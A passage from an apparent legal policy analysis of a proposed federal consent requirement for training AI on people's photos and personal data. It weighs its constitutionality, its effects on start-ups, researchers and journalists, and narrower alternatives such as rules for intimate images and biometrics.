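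The government would have a reasonable chance of defending a consent statute that had no exceptions. Exceptions for news, satire or politicians would make the statute fairer, but they would also make it depend on who is speaking and about what, as did the Vermont law struck down in Sorrell v. IMS Health. Justice Kennedy suggested in that case that a privacy law allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would be different. A drafter therefore has room for a few exceptions, but not for a long list written to satisfy each industry.

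The closest precedents under intermediate scrutiny, the standard the Court applied to age checks in *Paxton*, are two appeals over telephone records. In 1999 a federal appeals court in Denver threw out a rule requiring phone companies to get customers' permission before using their calling records for marketing, because the regulator hadn't shown that an opt-out would be inadequate. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a similar rule for sharing the records with outside marketers. It considered an opt-out only slightly less burdensome.

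A phone company can ask every customer for consent in the next bill, so the difference between a consent rule and an opt-out rule may be slight for it. A scraper could still use nearly all of its data under an opt-out rule but would lose nearly all of it under a consent rule. A court that noticed this difference could strike down the consent statute even under the more lenient constitutional test.

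Under strict scrutiny the government would have to prove that each milder alternative works less well.

| Alternative | The government's likely answer |
|---|---|
| A right to opt out | Most people don't know that a developer has their photo |
| Blurring or removing people | It spoils the data for models that draw or analyse people |
| Screening for abuse images | It leaves lawful family photos in the dataset |
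| Lawsuits over harmful outputs | The victim has to discover the output first |
| Consent only for intimate images and face scans | It doesn't protect children in ordinary pictures |

These answers are fair, but they hold only if training on an ordinary photo harms the person in it, and one photo barely affects a model. The government would have to argue that losing control over the picture is a harm in itself, and prove that this harm justifies such a broad rule. The developer would reply that the statute reduces privacy, because complying with it requires identifying people who are now anonymous. A court would probably strike down the broad statute.

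### A news photo, a crowd, a politician and an intimate image

A newspaper can print a photo of a police officer arresting a protester without asking either of them, but under the statute a developer couldn't use the same photo to train software that describes news pictures unless both agreed. An officer who had used too much force would have a reason to refuse.

In 1978 the New York Times Magazine put a picture of Clarence Arrington on its cover without asking him. New York's highest court ruled in 1982 that he couldn't sue the newspaper under the state's written-consent law, but could sue the photographer and the agency that had sold the picture. The legislature changed the law the following year to protect photographers and agencies, because newspapers would lose access to pictures if suppliers were afraid to sell them. A consent statute for AI training would need a similar rule for companies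 that train on news archives, which would again raise the question of who counts as the press.

If 300 people in a stadium photo are recognisable and each has a 99% chance of agreeing to its use in training, the chance that all of them agree is about 5%. Blurring the faces easily solves this problem, because a model can learn what a crowd looks like without recognisable faces. A court would therefore be skeptical of a rule requiring 300 signatures for one picture.

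The statute is hardest to defend when it covers a politician's photo. Voters have a strong interest in systems that can recognise a senator or summarise the senator's record, and a consent rule would let the senator block such uses. As written, Hawley's bill would let him sue a developer for training on news reports about him. Exempting officials is the obvious remedy, but drafters would also have to decide whether to exempt candidates, donors and former presidents.

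The government's position is much stronger for intimate images. The highest courts of Vermont and Minnesota upheld their states' bans on distributing such images without consent under strict scrutiny, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's ban under intermediate scrutiny. Those laws concerned distribution, so the government would still need to show that training causes a comparable harm. It could point to models that reproduce their training images or produce new sexual images of the same person. The Third Circuit's objection to requiring age records for visibly older performers doesn't apply to consent.

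### Who would gain and who would lose

Companies with many users would have the largest advantage under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because they could immediately show every user a new consent request and could afford to buy data from others. Their existing agreements wouldn't provide this advantage, since the bill invalidates consent that a platform buries in its terms or demands for unrelated uses.

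A start-up has no users to ask for consent. EFF's *California's A.B. 412* (Mullin, 2025) argued that a bill requiring developers to track every registered copyrighted work in their data would set an "impossible standard" and strengthen the largest companies. The argument is stronger for a consent record, because copyright owners can register their works but no register links faces to postal addresses. A start-up could buy consented data from a specialist, as many now buy computing power, but at something like Sony's prices it would get data on thousands of people, not millions.

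The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would hinder researchers who investigate datasets. The team that found résumés in CommonPool had to download and read them, and Human Rights Watch had to examine photos of Brazilian children to discover that LAION-5B linked to them. Under the bill, both groups would have used personal data without consent. A statute meant to protect people in datasets should exempt this kind of research, even at some constitutional risk.

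Journalists could lose tools that search or transcribe large archives if developers couldn't train them on recordings of real people. Photographers and the people who pose for them might gain, because developers would have to pay for pictures they now use for free.

For the people pictured, the strongest argument for the rule is that posting a photo for friends isn't agreement to anything else. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue more generally in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law. A consent rule would give the people pictured a real power to refuse. They would also get requests they don't want, and the people developers found hardest to reach would be missing from the data. Systems that recognise pedestrians or transcribe speech might then work worse for the people left out.

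### Narrower rules

A rule limited to intimate images would have the best chance in court and the smallest effect on other training. Most developers could comply by filtering out sexual images, as the makers of CommonPool tried to do. Any company that wanted to keep such images should have to contact each person directly rather than rely on a studio's forms. Because filters make mistakes, the law should punish developers for failing to screen properly, not for every image the filter misses.

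A biometric rule would copy Illinois's law and apply when a company measures faces or voices to recognise people. A trial judge has already upheld that approach under intermediate scrutiny in a case against Clearview. The rule wouldn't cover most image generators or language models, but it suits the companies it does cover, because a company whose business is identifying people has little basis to object that its consent records would identify them.

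Congress could also require consent only for new recordings that a company makes or pays for as training data, such as paid video calls, studio sessions and footage from cameras in workplaces or homes. The company deals directly with the people it records, so it can ask them while the camera is off and doesn't have to trace strangers. But a worker may not feel free to refuse an employer, so Washington's proposed limits on selling workers' data would protect workers better than a signed consent form. The rule would do nothing for people already in web-scraped datasets. It would also need to define clearly which recordings count as made for training, or companies would record for "security" and train on the footage later.

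Under any of these rules, an outside custodian could hold the names and signatures. A developer would receive only a code showing that a picture was cleared for a stated use, and a regulator could check a sample with the custodian. The custodian should delete copies of IDs after checking them, so that there is less to steal. Using a custodian would make a consent rule safer for the people pictured, but it wouldn't fix the constitutional problem with a rule that covers too much speech, because the developer would still have to leave out every picture without a code.
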